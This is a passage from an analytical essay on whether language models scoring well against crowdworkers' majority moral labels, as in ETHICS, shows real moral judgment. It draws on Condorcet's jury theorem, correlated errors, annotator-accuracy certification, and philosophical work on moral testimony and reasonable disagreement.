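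If independent judges are each right less than half the time, their majority vote is right even less often. With five judges who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

Some theoretical work on crowdsourcing assumes that workers meet Condorcet's conditions. Heinecke and Reyzin (2019), in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, show that the majority of n workers is wrong with probability at most 2exp(−n(1 − 2η)²/2), where η is the workers' average error rate. For 100 workers who are wrong 30% of the time, this bound is less than one in a thousand, and Heinecke and Reyzin use such votes as a "ground truth" for finding the best workers. But they assume that each worker has the same error rate on every item, which excludes items that mislead almost everybody.

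### What shared errors do to the theorem

People who vote in secret and never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to common causes, such as shared evidence, language or concepts, which usually make people right or wrong in the same cases.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as a jury grows, the accuracy of its majority converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. For example, if the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, every juror sees the same hair, and even an ideal observer would misinterpret it. A larger jury only makes the majority more likely to make the same mistake. In their model, jurors' votes are independent given the evidence, but not given the defendant's actual guilt or innocence. If ten jurors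 have wrongly acquitted a guilty defendant, the evidence was probably misleading, so the eleventh will probably acquit as well.

Suppose the evidence misleads on 10% of items and each judge has a 75% chance of reading it as an ideal observer would. A single judge is then right 70% of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), as before.

| Judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, 10% of items misleading |
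|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 82% |
| 25 | 98% | 90% |
| Very many | 100% | 90% |

The difference is small with five judges because most wrong majorities still happen by chance, but with 25 judges, almost all the remaining errors are errors the judges share.

Discarding items that people disagree on doesn't solve this. In the same example, a unanimous panel of five is right 90% of the time instead of 98.6%, and about 96% of the unanimous mistakes come from the misleading items. A filter like the one the ETHICS team used removes accidental errors well, but it keeps most of the shared ones because people agree on them.

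Like the jurors, moral annotators all judge from the same evidence, in their case a short text. In a detection task, the text may give a false impression of what its author meant, and adding annotators will only make the majority settle more firmly on that impression. In a verdict task, the annotators may also share an upbringing, a set of customs and the moral assumptions of their time.

Online voters may also influence one another, which makes their majority label less reliable. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) restates, in terms of ordinary correlation, an older model in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some fixed probability and otherwise judges alone. Suppose voters are right 70% of the time when they judge alone. If the leader is wrong and a share c of the others copy, only 0.7(1 − c) of the others will be right, which is less than half once c passes about 29%. Above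 that point, the majority of even a very large crowd is right only when the leader is. Reddit readers can usually see earlier comments before they vote, so 95% agreement among 100 of them may be much weaker evidence than the same agreement among 100 people who judged alone.

Researchers can't tell how much correlation between annotators lowers the majority's accuracy just from how often the annotators agree. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, notes that groups with identical correlations between pairs of voters can have very different majority accuracy.

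### Certifying a model without the true labels

Xu and colleagues try to show that a model is more accurate than people even though nobody has the true labels. Their method sets an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. If the model's lower bound is higher than the annotator's upper bound, the model must be more accurate than the average annotator.

The ceiling uses the agreement between annotators. With K annotators, it is

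U = √[(1/K²) ΣᵢΣⱼ P(ℓᵢ = ℓⱼ)],

where P(ℓᵢ = ℓⱼ) is the probability that annotators i and j give an item the same label. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that an annotator is at least as likely to be right when another annotator is right. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies, and averaging over all pairs gives the square of the average accuracy.

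This ceiling is on the high side because it counts agreement on wrong answers as correct. It also pairs each annotator with themselves, which counts as perfect agreement. Xu and colleagues therefore use a lower ceiling that leaves out these self-pairs. Their version is an approximation and can be slightly too low if annotators differ in accuracy.

The original ceiling holds without the assumption, even for a panel split into opposing moral camps. If a share r of the annotators is right about an item, two random draws from the panel (possibly the same person twice) agree with probability at least r². The average of r² across items is never less than the square of the average r.

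The floor is simply the model's ordinary score:

L = P(model's answer = aggregated label) ≤ P(model's answer = true label).

This inequality assumes that, on items where the aggregated label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true answer than any particular wrong one. With yes/no labels, this means the model is right on more than half of the majority's mistakes. Its score then understates its accuracy, because it loses more points for correcting the majority than it gains for repeating the majority's errors.

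In the 100-item example, two random annotators agree on 74.1% of items, so with a very large panel the ceiling is √0.741, or 86.1%. The model matches 88% of the true modal answers, which is above the ceiling, so it passes the test. With five annotators per item, the same model fails, because counting each annotator as agreeing with themselves raises the ceiling to 89.0% and noisy labels lower the model's score to 83.8%. Xu and colleagues also found certification easier with more annotators.

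Xu and colleagues tested the theory on their colour and shape counting tasks, where the right answers are known, and both assumptions held. Workers were 1.4 points more accurate than usual about colours, and 4.4 points more accurate about shapes, on images that another worker had got right. The researchers also trained one image model on 512 generated examples and a weaker one on 128. Both models were always right about colour where the crowd's pooled answer was wrong. Where the crowd was wrong about shape, the stronger model was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. These figures would fit 17 and 11 out of 19 images, so the weaker model's result is not much support for the second assumption.

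A bigger limitation is that these models learned to detect shapes in computer-generated images and then counted them. Their training didn't use the workers' answers, so it couldn't teach them the workers' miscounts, whereas training a classifier on annotators' moral labels can teach it the annotators' mistakes.

Xu and colleagues then applied the test to published results on two language datasets. On sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, the ceiling for the average annotator was 93.9%. BERT-large scored 94.9% and StructBERT 97.1%. The other dataset has pairs of sentences, labelled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The ceiling there was 87.9%, and SemBERT scored 91.9%.

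To allow for sampling error, the method subtracts a margin tₗ from the floor and adds tᵤ to the square of the ceiling, with both margins chosen so that the two bounds just meet. With N test items, the confidence is at least 1 − exp(−2Ntₗ²) − exp(−2Ntᵤ²). This lower limit was 99.99% for SemBERT, which had 10,000 test items, but at best 62% for StructBERT, which had 1,821. For BERT-large the formula gave a negative number, so its one-point lead came with no guaranteed level of confidence. No model passed on a version of the film reviews with five grades of sentiment, where the best score was 59.1% and the ceiling was 66.0%.

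These models date from 2020 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The 99.99% accounted only for sampling error, not for the chance that the second assumption was false. Xu and colleagues could check that assumption only on the counting tasks.

### When a model copies the crowd's mistakes

Suppose the majority is wrong on 10 of 100 yes/no items. A model matches the majority on 95 items, including those 10, and gets the other 5 wrong. A dissenter is right on all 100. Suppose also that 95% of annotators are right on each of the 90 items the majority gets right, and 20% are right on each of the 10 it gets wrong.

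| | Matches where majority is right (90 items) | Matches where majority is wrong (10 items) | Score against majority | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 85 | 10 | 95% | 85% |
| Dissenter | 90 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Average annotator | 85.5 | 8 | 93.5% | 87.5% |

The model outscores both people, though it is less accurate than either. The dissenter loses ten points for correctly disagreeing with the majority, and someone checking the scores might well think this person was careless.

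The model would also pass the certification test. Two random annotators agree on 88.25% of these items, so with a large panel the ceiling on the average annotator's accuracy is 93.9%, and the model's 95% agreement with the majority is above it. The ceiling is correct, since the average annotator is right only 87.5% of the time. The floor on the model's accuracy is wrong because the test assumes the model is right on more than five of the majority's ten mistakes, and it is right on none.

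For yes/no items, the relation between score and accuracy is

accuracy = s + w(1 − 2c),

where s is the score against the majority, w is the share of items on which the majority is wrong, and c is the share of those mistakes that the model or person repeats. The model has c = 1, which gives 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. The dissenter has c = 0, which gives 0.90 + 0.10 = 1. The score is an honest floor only if c is at most one half.

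Most annotators also repeat the majority's mistakes more than half the time, or the majority wouldn't have made them. A comparison with people therefore depends on whether the model repeats these mistakes more often than they do. The model's lead in accuracy equals its lead in matches where the majority is right, minus its lead in matches where the majority is wrong. Here that is −0.5 − 2, or −2.5 points.

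A model can still copy every mistake the majority makes and be more accurate than the average annotator. One that always gave the majority answer would be right on 90 of these items, compared with 87.5 for the average annotator. The average annotator disagrees with the majority on 6.5 items and is wrong on 4.5 of them, so always siding with the majority would improve their accuracy. A perfect predictor of the majority is more accurate than the average annotator exactly when dissenting votes are wrong more often than they are right. That seems very likely when dissent comes from haste or misreading, but much less certain when it comes from people who have thought about the question and reject the common view.

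### Moral majorities that were wrong

Condorcet's conditions probably hold well enough for many everyday items. Most people know that keeping the cash from a found wallet is wrong, and the few who answer otherwise may have misread the question. But a group can be right on most moral questions and still be wrong on a particular kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between the theorem's conditions. Making voters' errors independent requires holding their common influences fixed, and some of those influences will make most voters wrong.

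In 1958, for example, 4% of US adults told the polling company Gallup that they approved of marriages between Black and white people. According to Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages*, more people disapproved than approved until 1983, and approval did not pass 50% until 1997. Gallup (2021) found that approval had reached 94% by July 2021.

Gallup asked about approval, which isn't quite the same as a moral verdict, so this example is only a rough guide. Suppose a dataset builder in 1958 had put the question to five random adults, and everyone who didn't approve had answered "wrong". The majority label would have been "wrong" more than 99.9% of the time. At least four of the five would have agreed about 98% of the time, so a filter that removed contested items would nearly always have kept this one. A model that had learned the attitudes of the time would have matched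 the label, and the 4% of adults who approved would have been marked incorrect.

If the true answer was the same in 1958 and 2021, a large majority was wrong in one of those years, though the dates alone don't show which. The people in that majority had grown up with the same laws and customs, so their errors were not independent, and polling more of them would have made the wrong result look more certain.

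This matters most for the second certification assumption. A model might well correct the majority when annotators have overlooked a detail, such as that a customer who jumps the queue is only pretending to be ill. It is much less likely to correct a moral assumption found in both the labels and its training text. The test is therefore most trustworthy for moral datasets in which the majority's mistakes are mostly misreadings, but nobody can tell from the votes whether a dataset is like this.

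### Independent evidence of the true label

Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels where possible to check their assumptions. Nobody has an equivalent of Galton's scales or Goldberg's diagnoses for moral verdicts. Dawid–Skene labels are no substitute, because the algorithm infers them from the same votes. Evidence for checking the majority's accuracy need not be perfect, but its errors should have different causes from the panel's.

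The set would also have to be large, because only the items the majority gets wrong test the assumption. If the majority is wrong on 10% of items, a set of 200 items with trustworthy labels would include about 20 of its mistakes. A model would have to be right on at least 15 of those 20 to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that it corrects the majority's mistakes more often than it repeats them.

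Logic can sometimes expose a mistake without any true labels. Dietrich and List show in their 2026 paper that majority answers to linked questions can contradict one another even if every voter is consistent. Their example is about the climate, but a moral version is easy to construct:

| | Eating meat causes unnecessary suffering | If it does, eating meat is wrong | Eating meat is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
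| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them, so at least one of the three labels must be false. A model that matched all three labels would score 100% but contradict itself. Each of the three people would score 67%, even though each person's answers are consistent with one another. The contradiction doesn't show which label is false, and consistent answers can all be wrong.

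Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, use consistency to produce new verdicts for posts on the Reddit forum that supplied the longer ETHICS scenarios. A language model turns readers' explanations into weighted logical statements, and a solver searches for the verdict that fits them with the least contradiction. The results differed from the most popular verdict 62% of the time, and independent human evaluators agreed with the system 86% of the time. That is some evidence that popularity is a poor guide on this forum. It is weaker evidence that the new verdicts are true, because the evaluators may share the moral assumptions of the people who posted and voted. The language model's misreadings of the explanations could also affect the verdicts.

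Asking several other AI models is unlikely to help much, because their errors also overlap. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates how much error would remain if an unlimited number of equally accurate models voted. If each model is right 80% of the time and their errors are correlated within the range measured between open models from different families, a majority would still make 21% to 90% as many errors as a single model. At the upper end, it would be wrong on 18% of questions instead of 20%.

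Careful review by people outside the panel is probably the most practical check. Reviewers who have more time, know the relevant facts and cannot see the votes should catch many misreadings. Ideally, they would also come from societies or traditions that don't share the annotators' assumptions, and would give reasons for their judgments. Reviewers who disagree with the majority may be wrong themselves, but researchers can then assess their reasons and not just the number of votes.

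## Whether predicting the crowd counts as moral judgment

Reviewers who reject a majority label can explain why, but the label comes with no explanation, and a model can learn to match it without having a reason for it. Whether such a model is making moral judgments or only predicting people's answers depends partly on what judgment requires and partly on what makes moral claims true.

### Knowing what people think and knowing what is right

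Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) describes an engaged couple, Tom and Sara, who ask a friend whether it would be okay to request a larger contribution to their wedding from Tom's parents, who are wealthier than Sara's. They may only want to know how his parents would react, which is a question about psychology. But they might already know his parents would happily pay and still wonder whether it would be fair to ask. A friend could predict the parents' reaction perfectly and still be no help with the question of fairness.

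In the norms study by Strimling and colleagues, the prompt asked for the average US rating, so the models only had to answer the psychological question of what people think. When a prompt asks whether an act is wrong, the model's reply is at least phrased as a moral judgment, but it still only has to agree with the annotators to match the label.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that tests of models' ethics often conflate predicting human verdicts with sound moral reasoning. They draw an analogy with mathematics. Many people believe that division always makes a number smaller, so a program that perfectly predicted people's answers would repeat that mistake and be bad at mathematics. Kilov and colleagues count the study by Bulla and colleagues among the tests that take human judgments as the gold standard. Their objection fits that study less well, because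 the study used a detection task rather than a verdict task.

The practice they criticise is common. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated language models' moral competence. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard such as crowdworkers' answers. Only 27 assessed the quality of their reasoning.

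One can object that predicting well may require much of what judging requires. A program that predicts people's answers to sums it has never seen would have to do most of the arithmetic correctly and then add the common mistakes. Similarly, a model that predicts verdicts on new cases of queue-jumping has to respond to facts a good judge would also consider, such as how urgent the need is and how long everyone else will have to wait.

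There is some evidence that models do pick up on such facts. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had three leading models write checklists for analysing moral dilemmas, and the lists captured 84–89% of the content of philosophers' checklists. Lazar also co-wrote both of the sceptical papers above, so the two sides of this debate overlap. He and Zhu concede that their result doesn't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

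Sceptics reply that having the ingredients of a judgment is different from using them. The philosopher Joshua May, who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on a plan for testing models, explained the distinction to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. Moral performance means producing appropriate answers, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting "facsimile problem", the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. It also points out that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. That may be so, but no score could show moral judgment under such a demanding definition, so the definition doesn't help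 anyone interpret a particular score.

Agreement with majority labels therefore seems to measure only prediction, though the model may be doing more than predicting. A model that weighs reasons could get the same score as one that has learned which phrases tend to go with which verdicts.

### Whether consistency makes a better judge

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein give a more favourable account of machine-like judgment in their book *Noise* (2021). They use "noise" for unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, and argue that people neglect it as a source of error. For numerical judgments,

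mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Say that the right rating for the wrongness of some act is 7, and that a person's ratings of it average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The mean squared error is 4 + 4 = 8. If the person gave their own average rating every time, it would fall to 4. A model that applies people's standards without their lapses has the same kind of advantage, as Goldberg's models of clinicians did.

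The obvious objection is that the other 4 remains, because consistency doesn't correct an error that the person makes every time or that most people share. With yes/no answers, consistency can even make the person's answers to particular questions worse. Someone who sees through a common prejudice three times out of ten would never see through it if made perfectly consistent.

Defenders of consistency can answer that halving the error is still worthwhile, and that consistency matters for its own sake. One of the main examples in *Noise* is criminal sentencing. If two people commit the same crime in the same circumstances and one gets a much longer sentence because a different judge heard the case, they have a complaint even if nobody knows which sentence was right. Snoswell and colleagues also include consistency across morally similar situations in their account of a reasonable agent, though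 they don't think consistency is enough.

If people would judge better without their lapses, the natural remedy is a model of each person's own settled view, rather than the model that scores well on majority labels. In the kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues, a model of each participant could remove occasional departures from that person's usual choice while still favouring the less popular patient for participants who usually did. A model of the majority would replace those participants' choice with the more popular one, which an argument against lapses does not by itself justify.

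Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein count many lasting differences between judges as noise. This makes sense for a court or an insurance company, where it shouldn't matter which employee handles the case. But they reserve the term for unwanted variation, and they distinguish matters of judgment, on which people expect to roughly agree, from matters of taste. Annotators giving their own answers to a moral question are not obviously interchangeable in the way those employees are, and anyone who calls their differences noise is assuming that they ought to agree.

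Models may also be less consistent than the argument requires. A low temperature steadies a model's answers only when the wording stays the same. Kilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers reversed models' ethical verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content. This sensitivity is also a form of noise, and it would matter to anyone being judged, because the verdict could depend on how their case was worded.

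### Etiquette, morality and what makes a claim true

Predicting a consensus can amount to knowing the answer if the consensus is what makes the answer correct. Etiquette seems to work like this. If people in the US stopped minding when someone reads at the dinner table, doing so would no longer be rude. But breaking a neighbour's windows for a hundred dollars seems wrong because of what it does to the neighbour, and that would stay the same even if everyone came to approve of it.

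Many of the scenarios in the norms study, such as kissing at the movies, are closer to questions of manners, which consensus settles, than to moral wrongs. For these scenarios, GPT-4.5's low error is about the best evidence of expertise one could have, though the expertise is in American manners. Extending the result to moral wrongs would require an argument that consensus settles those too.

The boundary between manners and morality isn't perfectly sharp. In Sliwa's example, Anna can't always tell whether her emails are rude, so she relies on a friend who is a better judge. Sliwa argues that whether an email is rude depends on whether the recipient would be *reasonably* offended, so predicting people's reactions might not be enough even here. Some moral wrongs also depend on convention. Walking straight to the counter in a deli, for example, is unfair only if the people there are queuing.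 And a consensus about manners can settle what a custom requires without settling whether anyone should follow it, as with the etiquette of racial deference in the segregated American South.

Someone could still hold that morality is like etiquette, and that an act is wrong in a society whenever most of its members think so. A perfect predictor of the majority would then never be mistaken about morality there. But nobody who disagreed with the majority could be right. The 4% of US adults who approved of interracial marriage in 1958 would have been mistaken at the time, and would have become right some decades later without changing their minds. Most people find this very hard to accept, and it implies that moral reformers are mistaken until most people agree with them.

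Philosophers with *response-dependent* views, which connect morality to people's reactions, usually avoid this result by appealing to reactions under better conditions. In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), Roderick Firth analysed moral claims in terms of how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's situation, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, meaning the fullest imaginative acquaintance with it.

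Moral realists reject even these versions. Russ Shafer-Landau, in *Moral Realism* (2003), holds that no one's endorsement, actual or hypothetical, makes moral standards true. Much of this position's appeal comes from a problem that goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*. If ideal observers have good reasons for condemning an act, those reasons, rather than the observers' reaction, seem to make it wrong, and if they have none, it's unclear why their reaction should matter. Defenders of response-dependence often answer with the example of colour. A tomato is red, on a common view, because of how it looks to normal viewers in normal light, and few people find that arbitrary. Philosophers still dispute whether wrongness is enough like redness for this answer to work.

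The dispute matters less than one might expect for interpreting a benchmark score. If considered agreement makes an act wrong, a model that predicted considered agreement would have moral knowledge. But the labels record quick answers from five crowdworkers paid a small fee, which are at best evidence of what people would think with more time, more facts and less self-interest. On a realist view, the labels are at best evidence of facts that don't depend on opinion. On both views, the question is how good the evidence is, and the shared errors that undermine Condorcet's theorem can weaken it.

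Moral realism may give some reason to look beyond the majority. Sliwa quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who observes that if there are deep and unobvious moral facts, we would expect some people to be better placed than others to discover them. If those people could be identified, agreement with them would then be worth more than agreement with the majority.

Rejecting moral realism does not automatically favour the majority either. Hills (2013) notes in *Moral Testimony* that if moral truth is relative to each person, or if moral judgments merely express one's own attitudes, there seems to be no reason to trust someone else's moral judgment. The same would apply to the judgment of a majority of annotators. Of the views considered here, only the one that equates right and wrong with actual majority opinion makes the majority label correct by definition, and it is probably the least plausible.

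### Whether good judgment requires understanding

Suppose a friend is usually right, but you don't know why. She tells you that eating meat is wrong, and because of her record you believe her without asking for reasons. Hills calls a bare claim like hers *pure moral testimony*. Many philosophers find it odd to trust such testimony, though they wouldn't object to your trusting the same friend about whether animals can suffer.

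Hills's explanation is that you would lack moral understanding, which she treats as a set of abilities. In her account, someone who understands why the diabetic customer may skip the queue judges that this is permissible, judges correctly what makes it so, and can generally:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why it is permissible;
2. explain this in their own words;
3. reach the verdict from the reasons, such as the urgent need and the short delay for others;
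4. reach the right verdict in a similar case from the reasons that apply there;
5. supply the right reasons when given the verdict;
6. supply the right reasons when given the verdict in a similar case.

Scoring a model's yes/no answers tests at most its ability to get from the facts of a case to a verdict, which covers two of the six items. Even on those two, the model might use the facts only as signs of how annotators tend to vote. Chat models can also write explanations, often good ones, but an explanation may not reflect what led to the verdict. Snoswell and colleagues found no paper among their 69 that checked whether it did.

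Hills argues that understanding matters because it helps people judge new cases correctly and because it is part of acting well. She recalls Kant's example of two shopkeepers who both give the correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Only the first acts in a morally worthy way. Hills then imagines someone who gives the correct change only because somebody said it was right. That person's motive may be good, but they aren't responding to the reasons that make the action right. A model that gives the right verdict because annotators gave it is in a similar position at best.

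Sliwa disagrees that relying on moral testimony is a problem in itself, because people often have good grounds to trust someone else's judgment over their own. In one of her cases, Susan's friends are playing pranks on a new girl at school, and Susan can't tell whether this amounts to bullying. She worries that she is too lenient because they are her friends. Further thought could be just as biased, so she asks someone she trusts. Sliwa compares this to a doctor who asks a colleague to look at an X-ray because the patient is the doctor's friend. If Susan's adviser is reliable, Susan is more likely to do the right thing by the new girl.

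The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) similarly argues that the value of understanding may show that relying on testimony is often less than ideal, but not that it is bad or that people would do better to disregard reliable testimony. Hills partly agrees, accepting that certain people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. She says that trusting testimony typically falls short of a moral ideal, but not that it is always unacceptable.

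Put this way, the two positions are compatible. A model could give valuable moral advice without understanding it, like the phone app in Howell's *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2012), which answers moral questions as easily as a map app gives directions. According to Hills, Howell accepts that people can gain knowledge from moral testimony, but he worries about their character if the beliefs they gain this way remain cut off from their feelings, motives and other beliefs. That worry is about the user and doesn't make the advice less accurate.

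But Sliwa's defence depends on the adviser being reliable about the question at hand, and a model of the majority is reliable less often than a wise friend would be. She thinks testimony is no use on controversial questions such as whether to eat meat. An equally trustworthy friend might have said the opposite, and one can't tell which friend is right. The majority is reliable on questions like whether one may kill somebody out of anger, but hardly anyone needs to ask those. The model could be most useful on questions between these extremes, where most people would see the answer but a particular person might miss it through bias or inexperience. Susan's question may well be one of these.

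Sliwa's other reason for taking advice is that some people are better at making certain moral distinctions, often because of their experience. Hills recounts an example by the philosopher Karen Jones. Peter sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising any except the most blatant kind, and Jones argues that he should have accepted the word of the women he knew. Majority labels would not necessarily help him. If two annotators in a panel of five recognise the sexism in a remark and the other three are like Peter, the remark will be labelled as fine. A model trained on many such labels would learn to miss the sexism that Peter misses, and outscore the two people he ought to listen to.

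In the later paper *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa also rejects Hills's account of understanding. She argues that moral understanding just is the ability to know right from wrong. If she is right, we wouldn't need to look for a separate grasp of reasons in a model that knew right from wrong, though we would first have to establish that it did. Sliwa also thinks Hills's account can't explain why first-hand experience matters for moral understanding. A model trained on other people's descriptions of being cheated or humiliated doesn't obviously have such experience.

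### When a dissenting annotator has made no mistake

The positions so far mostly assume that each question has one correct answer. Snoswell and colleagues doubt this for most moral questions above a certain complexity. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, they argue that reasonable people can disagree on such questions, and that a moral "ground truth" is not an attainable standard for testing models except in extreme cases. They add that there is no neutral way to choose among methods of pooling a group's judgments.

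If they are right, labeling a contested item "not wrong" is inaccurate, because reasonable people are divided on it. An annotator who dissents on such an item has given one of the acceptable answers. She hasn't been careless, and she needn't have seen a truth that everyone else missed, as the dissenter who scored badly in the earlier example had.

Accepting either answer when both are reasonable can considerably change an above-human result. Suppose the 100-item example includes some such items, and everyone gets a point for either answer on them. On the rest, only the true modal answer counts as correct.

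| Items on which both answers count as correct | Average annotator | Model | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 88% | 7 points |
| The 20 closest | 90% | 96% | 6 points |
| The 20 closest and the 30 in the middle | 97.5% | 99% | 1.5 points |

How to interpret most of the model's lead depends on whether the quarter of people who dissent on the middle 30 items are making mistakes. In a real dataset, some probably are and others aren't. Asking people twice would help identify careless answers, but someone who dissents both times may have misread the item both times rather than hold different values.

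It also doesn't follow that every difference in values is reasonable. Many of the Americans who disapproved of interracial marriage in 1958 had settled views, but few people today would call theirs an acceptable answer. Somebody has to decide which disagreements to respect. If researchers accepted any answer that at least 10% of people give, they would have excluded the 4% of Americans who approved then. Asking ethicists instead would replace one panel with another. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the method of Kilov and colleagues as scoring models' reasoning against an ethicist baseline. It objects that this still relies on a human ground truth and won't generalise to a plurality of values, and it proposes to measure competence from structural conditions instead. But structure alone may be too weak a test, since a cruel set of views can be coherent.

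Snoswell and colleagues can reply that ruling out unreasonable answers is easier than finding the single correct one. A person can be sure that breaking the neighbour's windows for a hundred dollars is unacceptable without knowing exactly where the range of acceptable answers ends. They suggest that a reasonable agent stays within this range, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes, but they don't list agreement with the majority. Only 10 of the 69 papers in their survey assessed whether models' verdicts were reasonable, rather than whether they matched a particular answer.

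Another option is to use the full distribution of votes as the label. This describes the annotators much better than a single label does, and it no longer treats the minority as mistaken. It also makes the task explicitly about predicting opinion, so an excellent score would be evidence that a model can predict what people think, but wouldn't show who, if anyone, is right.

Snoswell and colleagues also want models to be *steerable*, meaning that users or communities can direct them towards different moral outlooks within reasonable limits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* lists much the same flexibility as one obstacle to assessing moral competence, because a model that can answer from several incompatible perspectives may have no stable standpoint of its own. This flexibility could well be an advantage when a model advises people with different values. But it makes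 it harder to say whose judgment a majority-label score measures, since the same model might have given the minority's answer under a different prompt.

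## Tests that separate judgment from prediction

To tell a good moral judge from a good predictor of the majority, researchers need a task on which the two would behave differently. Several teams have tried to design one, with mixed success.

### The reasons behind a verdict

Someone who judges well rejects a bad excuse because of what is wrong with it. A predictor can reach the same verdict just by predicting that most people would reject the excuse, so it could be right and still give a poor reason.

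*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts and reasons of people and models. The study used 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts, and favoured items that seemed to require moral thought. Seven language models and three annotators from a pool of five gave a verdict on each item. In three of the parts, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list.

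The strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority verdict on 88.3–88.9% of items. Two annotators agreed with each other 88.1% of the time on average. If every item had three yes/no verdicts, about 18% of items split 2–1. The average annotator would then have matched the majority 94% of the time with their own vote counted and 88% with it left out. The models therefore performed roughly as well as individual annotators.

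Agreement on reasons was lower. Where annotators could choose several moral principles, Machidon and colleagues divided the number of principles both parties chose by the number at least one of them chose. Two people who each pick two principles and have one in common score 0.33. For the other two rows of the table, the figure is how often both parties chose the same reason.

| Reasons compared | Two annotators | Two of the strongest models | Annotator and model |
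|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles, excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Main reason, excuses | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Main reason, what people deserve | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The annotators often disagreed about reasons, and their agreement with the models was only 0.03 to 0.10 lower than their agreement with one another. The last column includes the weaker models, so it may understate how well the strongest ones did.

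The clearest difference is in how people and models classified excuses. The annotators most often called an excuse irrelevant to the duty (37.9%), while the strongest models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). In one item, a driver who is supposed to pay at a toll booth says, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant, while every model called it morally wrong. Stealing a car is wrong, but the excuse fails because a thief owes the toll like any other driver.

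That difference of at least 19 percentage points is too large to come only from items on which people and models reached different verdicts. But on the items about what people deserve, such disagreements could account for the whole difference. Annotators chose "deserved" 52% of the time and the strongest models 44%, an 8-point difference, and these models disagreed with the majority verdict on 12–18% of the items.

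The verdict score was also a poor guide to how closely a model's reasons resembled people's. Claude and Gemini had almost the same score, but Gemini's choice of reasons was considerably further from the annotators'.

These results show that a model can match people's verdicts without matching their reasons. They are weaker evidence that the people's reasons were better, because those reasons came from five annotators with a broadly Central European background. A model could also pass this test by predicting which reasons are popular. Machidon and colleagues caution that the reason a model states may not be what produced its verdict.

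A stricter test would check whether the reason carries over to a new case. Suppose the driver at the toll booth says, "No, because I borrowed this car." Someone who rejected the first excuse as irrelevant should reject this one too, but someone who objected only because stealing is wrong would have no reason to. If a model rejects both excuses but explains the first only by saying that theft is wrong, its reason doesn't account for its verdicts.

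### Cases that divide people

If people split 55–45 on a question, a system predicting the majority answer should side with the 55%. A good judge might side with the 45% because their reasons are better, or say that both answers are reasonable.

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) tested models on such questions with 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum behind the longer ETHICS scenarios. They kept all 51,776 human verdicts, about 32 per dilemma, instead of reducing each set to a majority label. They asked each of ten models about each dilemma once per human verdict, at a temperature of 1. They then compared how often people and the model judged the act acceptable. If people did so 60% of the time and the model 90%, the gap is 0.30.

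Among single model families, OpenAI's had the smallest average gap from the human split, at 0.25. Drawing replies from a mixture of models reduced the gap to 0.22. The gap was small where at least 90% of commenters agreed, but it widened as they disagreed more. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, it was about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.3 for the mixture.

If people are split 50–50, a gap of 0.34 means the model gives one of the two verdicts about 84% of the time. Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgments only when consensus is high. But a model that always gave the majority verdict would show the same pattern, with a gap of 0.05 where 95% of people agree and 0.45 where 55% do. A good judge with settled opinions would show it too, because they would also give the same verdict every time. The test therefore shows that the models imitated the spread of opinion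 poorly, but not whether they were judging or predicting.

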